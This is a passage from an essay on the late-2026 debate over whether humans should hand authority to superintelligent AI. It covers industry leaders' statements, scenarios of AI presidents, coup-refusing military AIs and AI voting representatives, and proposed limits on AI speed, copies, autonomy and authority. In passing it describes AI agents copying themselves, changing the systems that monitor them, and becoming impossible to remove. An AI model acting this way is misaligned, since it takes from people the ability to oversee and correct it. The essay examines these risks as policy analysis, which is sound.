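In late 2026, AI companies began arguing publicly about whether people should deliberately give up control to AI. Yeni Safak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* cites a 25 November Axios report that some Anthropic employees close to Amodei think humans will and should safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic disputed this. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, had already rejected such a transfer. Altman and Brockman had also rejected it when explaining OpenAI's proposal for limits, and Altman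 said, "I don't want to be a Labrador," as Business Today reported.

Amodei called the claim that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". He wrote that people have always defended autocracy as more efficient than democracy, and that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He distinguished AI that governs from AI that does a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused rivals of talking about human agency while selling ever more automation, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*.

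His distinction is useful but hard to maintain. Drafting a budget, summarising the objections to it and ranking the alternatives are all tasks. A minister who relies on AI for all three still signs the budget but may no longer really be governing. Ball's imaginary company hands over its decisions in the same way, one sensible step at a time. Ball detests this outcome but admits that it is difficult to describe how people would stay in charge alongside vastly superhuman machines.

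Alexander defends some kinds of handover, but he considers "successionism", the view that AI should replace people regardless of what people want, very bad. He thinks of the state as a service provider, and sees nothing wrong with automating a service if machines do it better. In one example, military AIs are loyal to democracy itself and refuse to take part in a coup. In another, an honest and perfectly aligned AI runs for president against the usual politicians. In a third, every citizen has an AI representative that negotiates and votes as the citizen would with more time and knowledge, and the citizen can overrule it.

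These arrangements differ in how easily people could undo them. Voters can remove an AI president as long as elections still work, and citizens who overrule their representatives are still making the decisions. Armed machines that enforce their own understanding of democracy would be much harder to remove, and Alexander calls that arrangement "more final" than relying on human soldiers. If people could no longer take back control, even kind machines would be dominant in the sense used here. His argument also assumes that the AI is perfectly aligned, which nobody can yet verify. If that assumption is wrong, people have a chance to recover under an arrangement they can reverse.

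Mowshowitz opposes handing over control to AI but doubts that good intentions will prevent it. In his survey of the debate, he finds that every alternative he knows of is worse or would not last long, except not building superintelligence at all. He quotes roon, an OpenAI employee, who thinks that the organisations that have done best in recent decades did so by giving more of themselves to the machines. If that is true, organisations that hold back will tend to lose to those that don't, and one company's promise to hold back will not change much.

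### Limits on speed, number, autonomy and authority

Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment is a small test of a speed limit. The models lost their advantage over the coached debaters once they had to write at human pace and length, even though their intelligence was unchanged. Regulators could apply similar limits where AI deals with the public or acts on shared systems such as markets. But the slowed models were still as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters, and a company could run a million of them at once.

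A limit on intelligence would therefore have to be combined with a limit on the number of running AI copies. Governments could limit copies by limiting chips, since every running copy needs some. Most compute caps cover only training, so governments would also have to count the chips that run models.

*Autonomy* is harder to limit because customers pay for it. Stock lists measures that researchers once urged, including keeping AI development off the internet and forbidding AI to write code or control outside devices. Companies now sell products that do what these measures would have prevented. A narrower rule might survive, such as requiring a person's approval before an agent moves large sums of money, copies itself to new computers or changes the systems that monitor it.

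Limits on *authority* are most directly relevant to gradual disempowerment. A law could reserve certain decisions for people however capable machines become, including decisions about the use of lethal force, criminal sentences, the appointment of officials and the control of large companies. Such a law would have to bind every competitor, for the same reason a ban on superintelligence would.

People also need time to make the decisions reserved for them. An official who approves 1,000 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. At ten minutes each, the official could review only 48, and the office would need 20 more people to review the rest. So a serious limit on AI's authority also limits how fast AI can work and how many decisions it can prepare, which is why it would be expensive.

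Governments could check whether such a limit was working by counting how often officials overrule the machines and by running drills in which a ministry, bank or power grid has to run for a few days without its AI systems. If the staff could no longer do this, people would already have lost much of their control there, even if the law still put them in charge.
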